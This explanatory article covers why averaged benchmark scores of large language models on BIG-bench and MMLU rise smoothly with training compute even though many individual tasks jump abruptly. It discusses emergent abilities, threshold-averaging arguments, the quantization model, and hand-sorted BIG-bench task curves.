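# Smooth scaling of average benchmark scores in large language models: what the BIG-bench and MMLU averages show

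## What is averaged, and what it is plotted against

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers test these models on benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers, and often average a model's scores over all the tasks in a benchmark. When a developer trains a series of models with increasing amounts of computation, that average often rises smoothly, even where scores on single tasks jump, stall or fall. This difference matters to forecasters because a smooth curve is easy to extend to models that nobody has trained yet.

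### Two benchmarks

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, began when Google researchers asked others in the field for difficult and varied tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023). *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it was released in 2022 with 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Their subjects include linguistics, childhood development, mathematics, biology, social bias and software development. In one task, "odd one out", the model gets a list of words such as glass, head, arm, leg, hand and foot, and must pick the one that does not belong (glass). In another, it must name the film that a row of emoji depicts.

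Many different people contributed the tasks, so the scoring rules also differ. Most tasks use accuracy, the share of right answers. Others use BLEU, which measures how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference text. Equal scores on two tasks can therefore mean very different things. *ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists scores for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, next to those of human raters. After three worked examples, GPT-3 scored 0.19 on both the emoji task and a task named after the word game Codenames. The average human scored 0.93 on the emoji task and 0.18 on Codenames, which is scored with BLEU.

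The number of tasks in the average depends on how the scores are filtered and whether subtasks are counted separately. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) filtered the scores in BIG-bench's public repository, dropping, for example, any task with fewer than 100 examples or on which every model scored zero. This left 56,143 records from 51 models in six model families (a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe). The records cover 134 tasks, which divide further into 313 subtasks. Averaging over subtasks gives a task with ten of them ten times the weight of an undivided task, and dropping the tasks that no model can do removes the flattest curves from the average.

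MMLU, the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, is far more uniform. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, largely out of practice material for real examinations. Every question has four options. One high school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23; the answer is 76. Usually, the prompt contains up to five solved questions from the same subject followed by the new one, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. The chance level is 25%. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 90%.

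### From item scores to one number

Turning thousands of item scores into one average takes two decisions. One is whether to give equal weight to every task or to every item. BIG-bench averages usually weight tasks equally. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy across all the questions, so larger subjects count for more, and the subjects differ a great deal in size. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaned version of the data with 13,232 items in 56 subjects. The smallest subject has 91 items and the median subject 173, while professional law has 1,534 and moral scenarios 895. These two make up 18% of the items but under 4% of the subjects. Both were among GPT-3's weak subjects, so averaging over items gave them about five times the weight they would have had in an average over subjects.

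The other decision is whether to adjust for chance. The standard adjustment rescales each task before averaging:

adjusted score = (raw score − chance level) / (maximum score − chance level)

After this rescaling, guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU becomes 0.25, because it is about 19 points above the guessing score, out of a possible 75. BIG-bench uses a rescaling of this form, with a low and a high reference score for each task, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on choosing training data, calls its version "centered accuracy" and averages it over 22 tasks. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score, as *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) explains for the same set of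 tasks.

A hypothetical benchmark with two tasks shows how much these choices matter. Task A has 900 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and Task B has 100 free-response questions, on which guessing scores zero.

| | Task A | Task B | Mean over tasks | Mean over items | Chance-adjusted mean over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 0% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 0 |
| Model X | 55% | 20% | 37.5% | 51.5% | 0.30 |
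| Model Y | 40% | 50% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 0.35 |

Model X leads by ten points if every item counts equally, but model Y leads if every task counts equally. In the first row, a model that knows nothing gets 12.5%, which is not the chance level of either task. Almeida, Pires and colleagues (2025) cite this problem as their reason for adjusting scores in *PoETa v2*, a benchmark for Portuguese.

These choices affect the shape of a curve as well as its height. If task A suddenly became easy at some model size, the mean over items would rise by nine tenths of the jump and the mean over tasks by only half. Chance adjustment preserves the shape of each task's curve because it only shifts and stretches it, but it stretches some tasks more than others. A raw gain of ten points becomes 20 on a task with two options and about 13 on a task with four, and stays ten on a task with free answers. The adjusted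 average therefore gives more weight to gains on tasks with few options.

### Training compute and loss

The horizontal axis of these plots usually shows training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training the model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard estimate. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter (the parameters are the network's adjustable numbers), and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust them, takes about twice as many again. That makes six in all:

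C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Some plots use the number of parameters instead of compute. This often makes little difference within one model family. All eight sizes of GPT-3 trained on the same 300 billion tokens, for example, so their compute is proportional to their size. But parameter counts can mislead when comparing different families. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its Gopher model but used a similar amount of compute.

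What more compute improves most dependably is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3, and at one in five the loss would be 1.6. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with compute well divided between model size and data, the loss follows a power law:

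L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant that they fitted to their models. Because the exponent is small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%, from any starting point. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the law into a straight line with a slope of −0.050. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) followed the line for another two orders of magnitude of compute and saw only slight departures from it.

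The line cannot continue forever, because text is never perfectly predictable, and Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten before the loss reached zero. Other versions of the law add a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, with slopes that differ between experimental regimes, rather than as a theorem, which seems right here too.

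Score plots have a logarithmic compute axis, on which each step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, for two reasons. Under the power law, each such step cuts loss by the same proportion. Also, the largest GPT-3 used 1,400 times the compute of the smallest, so on an ordinary axis the seven smaller models would crowd into the first 8% of the width. But the logarithmic axis makes the trend look more impressive, because a straight line on it means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor, for example ten times the compute for every five points.

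### Why a score has to bend

Accuracy lies between 0% and 100%, unlike loss, which has no upper limit, so a rising straight line can't fit it at every scale. Suppose an average stands at 40% and gains ten points with every tenfold increase in compute. It would reach 100% after six increases and 110% after a seventh. The same line would reach zero after four tenfold cuts in compute and then turn negative, while real models level off around chance.

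Forecasters therefore often fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat at the top. With x for the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and for a score that starts from zero:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

The midpoint m is the value of x at which the score reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. For a task with chance level c, multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − c) and adding c makes the curve run from c to 1. In the original formula, the logarithm of the odds, ln(S / (1 − S)), rises linearly with x. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) write the relation in this linear form in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, but with error rates instead of scores.

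With k = 1, the score at five points a factor of ten apart, centred on the midpoint, is 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The middle stretch is so nearly straight that it would be hard to tell the sigmoid from a line using only models in that range, although the two diverge soon beyond it. With k = 10, the score goes from 1% to 99% while compute grows by a factor of about eight. The two largest versions of GPT-3 are more than 13 times apart in compute, so a curve that steep could rise from 1% to 99% between them. On a plot of the eight GPT-3 models, this would look like a jump even though the formula is smooth.

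Sigmoids can describe single questions as well as whole tasks. Xie and colleagues use a classic statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance that a language model answers a question correctly is a sigmoid function of its capability. Each question has one parameter for how easy it is and another for how sharply it separates strong language models from weak ones.

### Emergent abilities and the puzzle

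Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave jumps of this kind a name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and argue that it therefore could not have been predicted by extrapolating a curve fitted only to the smaller models. On a plot, the score stays near chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance. This is the most common definition in the academic literature, according to the survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Strictly, it requires only that the ability be absent and then present, but many writers add that the change is sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes capabilities that appear suddenly, then notes that the suddenness is disputed.

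In a much-cited case, GPT-3's score on a BIG-bench arithmetic task (three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication) stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, with the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA jumped similarly at about 10²³ FLOP. The two largest sources for Wei's later list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, are BIG-bench, with 67 entries, and MMLU, with 51.

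Averages had already shown a smoother trend by then. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues plotted the aggregate score on 42 accuracy-based benchmarks against model size for all eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The aggregate improved steadily with size when the prompt contained no worked examples, and it improved faster when the prompt included them. They presented the plot as a rough impression of the overall results and warned readers not to treat it as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a survey of the field, reprinted an adapted version.

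So one series of models produced both a steady average and an abrupt gain in arithmetic. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) also reports both patterns, across 74 BIG-bench tasks. Average accuracy on these tasks tracks how well a model predicts text, regardless of the model's size, while a handful of the tasks improve abruptly once prediction passes a certain quality. An average can also rise abruptly. Wei and colleagues include the MMLU average, a mean over 57 subjects, in their list of emergent abilities. These results raise the question of how an average can rise steadily when some of the scores in it jump, and why it sometimes does not.

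## Theory: how many abrupt curves average to a smooth one

### Counting thresholds

Imagine a benchmark whose tasks are as abrupt as they could possibly be. Each task has a threshold, an amount of training compute below which models can only guess and above which they answer everything correctly. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute, c the chance level, and F(x) the share of tasks whose thresholds lie below x. Those tasks score 1 and the rest score c, so the average is

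A(x) = c + (1 − c) × F(x)

A slightly larger model gains only the tasks whose thresholds lie between its own compute and that of the smaller model. The slope of the average therefore measures how densely the thresholds lie at that point:

slope of A at x = (1 − c) × (share of thresholds per order of magnitude of compute at x)

The average rises steeply where many thresholds are close together and stays flat where there are none. Evenly spaced thresholds produce a straight line on the logarithmic axis, while two tight clusters produce two steep rises with a flat stretch between them.

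Suppose a benchmark has 200 four-option tasks, and accuracy on each jumps from 25% to 100% at its own compute threshold. The thresholds are normally distributed on a log scale, centred on 10²³ FLOP. Their standard deviation is one order of magnitude in one version of the benchmark and 0.2 orders of magnitude in the other.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Average, spread of 1 | Average, spread of 0.2 |
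|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 37% | 25% |
| 3 × 10²² | 48% | 25.5% |
| 10²³ | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 × 10²³ | 77% | 99.5% |
| 10²⁴ | 88% | 100% |

Both versions have the same number of tasks, and every task jumps by 75 points. Only the wide spread gives a smooth average, which never climbs faster than 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. With the narrow spread, the average makes 95% of its rise while compute grows about sixfold, a smaller increase than the one between the two largest versions of GPT-3.

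Adding tasks would make each jump smaller but leave the narrow curve just as steep. With 20,000 tasks instead of 200, each jump would move the average by less than 0.004 points instead of 0.375. More tasks would also give a more reliable estimate of how the thresholds are distributed. If the thresholds are a random sample, the average at 10²³ FLOP is uncertain by about 12 points with ten tasks and by under three with 200.

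If tasks have unequal weights, F(x) becomes a weighted share, and one heavily weighted task can cause a visible step in the curve. Professional law could do this in an MMLU average taken over items.

### Tasks that rise gradually

Real tasks rarely go from chance to perfect accuracy at a single point. Suppose instead that each task follows a sigmoid with its own midpoint and the same steepness k. Each task then raises the average over a range of compute, so the slope of the average is a smoothed version of the density of midpoints.

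The amount of blurring is easy to work out. A rise has a spread just as a set of thresholds does: treat its slope as a distribution along the compute axis and take the standard deviation. For a sigmoid this is 1.81/k. The spread of the average's rise then follows from

(spread of the average)² = (spread of the midpoints)² + (1.81/k)²

For steep tasks with k = 10, 1.81/k is only 0.18. If the midpoints have a spread of 1, the average has a spread of 1.02, almost the same as if the tasks were perfect steps. For gradual tasks with k = 1, the average has a spread of at least 1.81 even if all the midpoints coincide. So the average of abrupt tasks is smooth only if their midpoints are scattered.

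The same reasoning applies within a task, because a task's score is an average over questions. The score can rise gradually even if the answer to each question flips from wrong to right at a single scale, as long as different questions flip at different scales.

### What averaging does to noise

Averaging also smooths a curve by cancelling errors. A task's score can land above or below its trend because the task has few questions, because the wording of the prompt happens to suit the model, or through luck in training. Let s be the standard deviation of these errors and r the average correlation between the errors of two tasks. The sum of N errors has a variance of Ns² from the tasks themselves plus N(N − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives

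variance of the mean = s²/N + (1 − 1/N)rs²

If s = 15 points and N = 57, the number of subjects in MMLU, the average has a typical error of 2.0 points when the errors are independent and 8.4 points when their correlation is 0.3. Adding tasks shrinks s²/N towards zero but doesn't change rs². With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of tasks would therefore leave a typical error of 8.2 points, and 57 tasks cancel errors about as well as three independent ones would.

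The correlation here is between tasks' errors around the trend. Scores on most tasks rise together as compute grows, but that alone would not correlate their errors. Anything that affects a whole model would, such as training text unusually rich in exam questions, and scores across released models share a large common factor. For the same reason, averaging does not smooth out a jump that many tasks make together. This seems to have happened on MMLU, where many subjects rise above chance at about the same point.

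### The quantization model

So far the thresholds have simply been given. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a reason why they might be spread out, which also connects abrupt abilities to the power law for pretraining loss. They make three assumptions:

- What a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta: a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. A network either has a quantum or lacks it.
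- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so well-trained networks acquire them in a fixed order, the most useful first. A larger network just gets further down the list.
- The frequencies with which quanta help to predict text follow a power law.

Under the last assumption, quantum number k on the list helps with a share p_k of all tokens:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum. The loss on a token is b before the network has learned the relevant quantum and a afterwards. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of a, plus an extra b − a on every token that depends on a later quantum:

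L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...)

Replacing the sum by an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

This is a power law in the number of quanta. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of size with the same exponent α. If training data limits learning and a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with exponent α/(α+1). This exponent is smaller because later quanta are rarer, so the network needs more text to find enough examples of each.

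The network learns quantum k once its size passes a threshold, the point at which it can hold k quanta. Each order of magnitude of size contains ten times as many of these thresholds as the one before, but each threshold affects fewer tokens. The two effects nearly cancel when α is small. At α = 0.083, each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by 83% as much as the previous one did. The loss curve therefore falls smoothly even though it consists entirely of steps.

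The model also accounts for differences between benchmark tasks. A task that draws on quanta from across the list should improve gradually, while one that depends on a single quantum, or on several close together, should improve abruptly. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could predict an ability by estimating how often that ability would help predict the training text. This would be hard for most abilities of interest, because the forecaster would need to know which quanta the ability requires and how often each one is useful.

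### Parity experiments

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data built from known subtasks. In a parity task, the network has to determine whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even, and it has to discover which positions count. They made 500 subtasks, each with its own three positions out of 100, and added 500 control bits to show which subtask applied. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

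They then trained small networks with one hidden layer, varying its width from 10 to 500 neurons and, in separate runs, the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The mean loss fell roughly as a power law in both cases. The loss on individual subtasks stayed flat up to some scale and then dropped, and the networks generally learned the more frequent ones first.

Not all the measured exponents matched the theory. For training time, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45 because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than the theory predicts. The experiment shows that abrupt steps can produce a smooth power law, but it isn't evidence that language has this structure, because Michaud and colleagues built both the separate subtasks and the power law into the data.

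Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the perfect steps with sigmoids. In their simplified network, the learned share R of skill k after training time T is

R = 1 / (1 + B × e^(−g × p_k × T))

where p_k is the skill's frequency, B depends on the starting point, and g on the learning rate and the size of the target. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill that is half as common follows the same curve but takes twice as long. On a logarithmic time axis, all skills therefore have curves of identical shape, shifted sideways by different amounts, which is the case of scattered midpoints again. Adding up the losses, weighted by frequency, gives a power law in training time with exponent α/(α+1), as in the quantization model.

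They also compared this formula with a real two-layer network learning five parity skills. After fitting one constant to a network that had learned a single skill, they could predict when each of the five would emerge. The most common skill was about 13 times as common as the rarest.

An average can change much more gradually than the individual tasks in it. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this effect for 64 parity tasks with different frequencies. The transition in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's transition. More frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and the time of learning.

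In Minniti and colleagues' theory, the order in which a network learns skills depends both on how frequent each skill is and on how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared. On one task they highlight, the loss first dropped to a plateau when the network learned the task's own parity, then collapsed when it learned the shared one. If many tasks needed the same component, they would have a common threshold, and their average would jump too. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on large language models, and they say it is unclear how far it extends to skills that may develop gradually.

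### Evidence from language models

For real text, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven models on each of about ten million tokens. The models came from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert between tokens and the network's internal numbers. The mean loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the first six models, but the seventh departed from it.

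On some tokens the loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. But on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The theory can accommodate this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but then it becomes hard to tell apart from a theory in which learning is gradual. The sharp drops are also weak evidence because there was only one training run per size, so some of them could be noise. Michaud and colleagues raise both problems, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

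They also looked for quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they computed how a change in each parameter would affect the loss, then grouped tokens with similar patterns. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model continues a numbered sequence. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08, given the exponent for the loss. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. When they applied the same method to the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4, they got about −1.1. The Pythia result is therefore consistent with the theory, but the method is too imprecise to test it well.

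Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found abrupt steps at a finer level than the token. They followed small models of fixed size through training, so their horizontal axis is training steps. Their method takes the change in loss on each token between two checkpoints and divides it among different directions in which the parameters moved. It then adds up the changes along each direction and groups tokens with similar curves.

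One of the models, with 9 million parameters, learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves revealed which digit of the answer each token was, but not whether the sum required carrying a one. Tokens with a carry made up at most 51% of any group. Splitting the loss by direction before grouping the tokens produced a group in which the share was 97%. About a third of the new groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. A model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, gave similar results for grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

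This supports the idea that a model can learn in discrete steps while its loss falls smoothly. But the loss on the tokens in these groups also mostly fell smoothly, and the steps were visible only along particular directions in parameter space. A benchmark measures whether answers are right, so these steps need not appear as jumps in any task's score. It is also not known whether the same holds for large models, because the method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

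### EdgeBench

The largest direct demonstration of smoothing by averaging is in a different setting, *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance. *EdgeBench* gave AI agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks, including scientific data analysis, software engineering, formal proofs and games. Agents could submit work repeatedly and receive feedback, and each curve shows the best score so far against elapsed time. Five models attempted each task three times.

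The horizontal axis here is the time that already-trained models spent interacting with the task, not training compute. EdgeBench is therefore evidence about how averaging affects jagged curves, but it does not show how scores depend on a model's size or training.

Single tasks had long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. In one, the agent had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. Averaged over all 134 tasks, the curves closely followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of time:

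S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it, and β is the steepness. R², the share of the variation in the score that the curve accounts for, averaged 0.998 across the five models. The fit error fell steadily as Zhu and colleagues averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134.

An R² of 0.998 is limited evidence for the sigmoid, because the average of best-so-far scores can never fall, and a formula with three adjustable numbers can match most rising curves well. Even a straight line in the logarithm of time missed by only 0.72 points on average, compared with 0.39 for the sigmoid. Fits to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within a point, but by the sixth hour the models had only two to five points left to gain.

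An appendix derives the sigmoid from a model in which each task consists of many small units of score, and the units an agent has already unlocked help it unlock others. The rate of progress is then proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the unlocked share, so progress is slow at first, when the agent has little to build on, and slow again near the end, when little is left to gain. If harder parts of a task take exponentially more searching, the result is a sigmoid in the logarithm of time. The score on a task with a few large units still rises in abrupt steps, and a theorem states the conditions under which averaging many such tasks gives one smooth sigmoid.

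Two of those conditions are that the tasks' midpoints line up and that their steepness is similar. This is nearly the opposite of the threshold argument, in which the average is smooth because the midpoints are scattered. In the theorem, all tasks share one gradual curve, and averaging removes the irregularities around it, much as it removes independent errors. The derivation includes an identity that shows what happens when the midpoints differ:

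mean of x(1 − x) over tasks = X(1 − X) − variance of x across tasks

where X is the average score. For perfectly abrupt tasks, every x is 0 or 1, so the left-hand side is zero at all times even as the average climbs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that scattered midpoints can also give a smooth S-shaped average, and that the fitted midpoint and steepness would then only summarise how the tasks' midpoints are distributed.

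The quality of the fit doesn't settle which of the two explanations holds for the 134 tasks. If the score on each task rose abruptly and the logarithms of the thresholds were normally distributed, the average would follow a cumulative normal curve. That curve missed the data by 0.398 points, and the sigmoid missed by 0.390. Zhu and colleagues prefer the sigmoid because agents build on earlier work. On 17 tasks, one continuous run of 12 hours scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1. This is good evidence that agents use what they have learned during a run, but they could still make their breakthroughs at very different times on different tasks.

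### When averaging creates a jump

Everything above concerns tasks that improve, but if some get worse while others get better, the average can hide a change that is already under way. Suppose half the questions on a four-option test are easy and half are hard. Across five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, accuracy is 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% on the easy half, and 20%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 20% on the hard half. The average stays at 25% for the first three models and then rises to 30% and 35%, although accuracy on the easy half rises throughout.

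Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report a pattern like this in real scores. They tested 56 models on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian. To see small changes, they replaced accuracy with the average of −(1 − p)² over questions, where p is the probability a model gives to the right option relative to all the options. Higher scores are better. They then sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty.

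On hard questions, scores fell with compute and later recovered. On easy ones, they rose, dipped, and then rose again. Below about 3 × 10²² FLOP, these opposite changes roughly cancelled, so the overall score was flat. Near that point, scores on the easy questions began to rise again, and once scores were rising in both groups, the overall score climbed sharply.

They explain the decline on hard questions by proposing that models first learn a simpler task that gives the wrong answers. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave a probability of only 0.18 to the correct answer (from cold to hot without external energy) and 0.29 to the opposite, which would be correct without the word "doesn't". For the easy questions, they cite similar dips that other researchers have found as neural networks get larger.

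The grouping may account for part of the pattern. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, then plotted opposite trends for those same models. Very small models spread their probability almost evenly over the options. If slightly larger ones become more confident without becoming more accurate, they will favor the right answer on some questions and a wrong one on others. Sorting the questions by these models' scores would then produce one group that improves and another that declines, even if the questions fell into those groups by chance. Defining difficulty with one set of models and plotting the trends with another would test this.

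Wu and Lo also used the pattern to predict performance above the threshold. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU this reproduced the rise in accuracy, which a single sigmoid fitted to overall accuracy missed. It was not a full forecast, because they located the threshold by looking at the complete curve and chose the shapes of the two fitted curves after seeing the trends. They also say that some emergent abilities may not show this pattern.

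### One average, many possible sets of task curves

The 200 abrupt tasks whose thresholds have a spread of one order of magnitude averaged 37%, 62.5% and 88% at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. If 200 identical tasks instead all followed one gradual sigmoid from 25% to 100%, with its midpoint at 10²³ FLOP and k = 1.81, they would average 35.5%, 62.5% and 89.5%. The differences are under two points, which is less than the error that would remain with 57 independent tasks in the earlier example. With a slightly different distribution of thresholds (logistic instead of normal), the two averages would be exactly the same.

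The two benchmarks differ sharply on individual tasks. At 10²³ FLOP, every gradual task is at 62.5% and will keep improving. Half of the abrupt tasks are already at 100%. The other half are still at 25%, and those tasks' scores so far don't indicate when they will rise.

Many cases between these extremes give an average with the same spread, because that spread depends only on the sum of the squared spread of the midpoints and the squared width of each task's own rise. Swapping the thresholds of any two equally weighted tasks also leaves the average unchanged, so the average can't show which task will rise next. A decline on one task can also be hidden in the average if another task gains as much over the same range.

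The scores on individual tasks do contain that information, and those of a single model near the midpoint would distinguish the two benchmarks. Its 200 task scores would be identical on the gradual benchmark and have a standard deviation of 37.5 points on the abrupt one.

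## The BIG-bench average and the task curves beneath it

The average score on BIG-bench rises with model size. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), by 75 experts, reprints a plot of this trend from the original BIG-bench paper by Srivastava and colleagues. The report describes scores on such broad benchmarks as strongly associated with the number of parameters, and with compute more generally.

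The plot shows models that developers had already trained and tested. The pattern makes it plausible that the next model will land near the same line, but the plot isn't a record of successful forecasts. The experts conclude that scale partly predicts a model's aggregate score, but they consider it unclear whether anyone can reliably predict far in advance if and when a specific ability will appear.

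### Linearity and breakthroughness

Srivastava and colleagues also scored the shape of each task's curve on linearity and breakthroughness. Ye and colleagues quote the definition of linearity as "the extent to which performance improves reliably with scale". Breakthroughness is the extent to which models can learn the task only beyond some critical size. Berti and colleagues present both scores as indicators of emergence and name three tasks with high breakthroughness: detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements, and modified arithmetic, where the scores of GPT-3 and LaMDA jumped. Tasks with high linearity include questions about facts from Wikidata and "linguistic mappings", such as forming plurals and past tenses.

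Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, whose work Berti and colleagues discuss, used a related measure of abruptness. They divided the gap between a task's highest and lowest scores by the median change from one model size to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gap is 85 points and the changes are 5, 10 and 70. The median change is 10, so the result is 85/10 = 8.5. If the same rise came in three equal steps, the result would be 3.

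Schaeffer and colleagues counted a curve as emergent only if this number was above 100. Berti and colleagues find that too strict and would also consider values between 20 and 100. They seem right, because scores of 5%, 6%, 5% and 90% would give only 85. Almost anyone would call that curve a jump, but a single point of noise between the small models is enough to disqualify it.

### 210 tasks sorted by hand

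Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand instead, and published the lists in an appendix. Counting the entries gives these totals:

| Behaviour as models get larger | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improves smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Flat (no model beats guessing) | 45 | 21% |
| Above chance but unrelated to scale | 27 | 13% |
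| Gets worse | 5 | 2% |
| Unclassifiable | 8 | 4% |

PaLM is a family of Google models from 2022, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues applied their own definition of emergence but set no numerical cut-off for "near chance", because they thought any rule would involve a subjective choice. Two of them worked through the tasks together and agreed on every task they labelled emergent. This procedure is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how often two people working separately would have chosen the same labels.

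The labels don't always match the formal measures either. Of Berti and colleagues' three examples of high breakthroughness, two are on the emergent lists, but the third, identifying chemical elements, is on the smooth list. Of the eight unclassifiable tasks, three had too few examples and three had incomplete results. Another, "arithmetic", emerged at one billion parameters, too early for any of the categories.

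Under these labels, 58 of the 210 BIG-bench tasks (28%) improved smoothly with scale and 67 jumped, so smooth tasks are a minority even of the 125 that improved. The labels therefore don't support the common summary that most BIG-bench tasks improved smoothly with scale. That summary may come from the fact that most tasks (143) were not emergent, but more than half of those were not smooth either.

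Other ways of counting would support the claim better. "Natural instructions" counts as one task on the smooth list, but Ye and colleagues' data divide it into at least two dozen subtasks, so smooth curves may well make up a larger share of subtasks than of tasks. The choice of score also matters, since on six emergent tasks the models' loss improved while their accuracy stayed near chance.

The 42 tasks that emerged with PaLM are weaker evidence of abruptness than they look. PaLM's three sizes are about eight times apart in compute, so a fairly gradual rise between two of them could look abrupt. Scale also can't be the whole explanation for 14 of the tasks, including the odd-one-out and emoji tasks. PaLM's middle version beat chance on these, while the largest versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both have more parameters and used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM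 may have benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from the way it splits numbers into digits.

Tasks that look alike often ended up on different lists. Simple arithmetic improved smoothly, modified arithmetic emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and multistep arithmetic stayed flat. The Swedish-German proverb task improved smoothly, the Swahili-English one emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and the English-Russian one emerged only with PaLM. One version of BBQ Lite, a social-bias test, improved smoothly, and another is among the five tasks that got worse.

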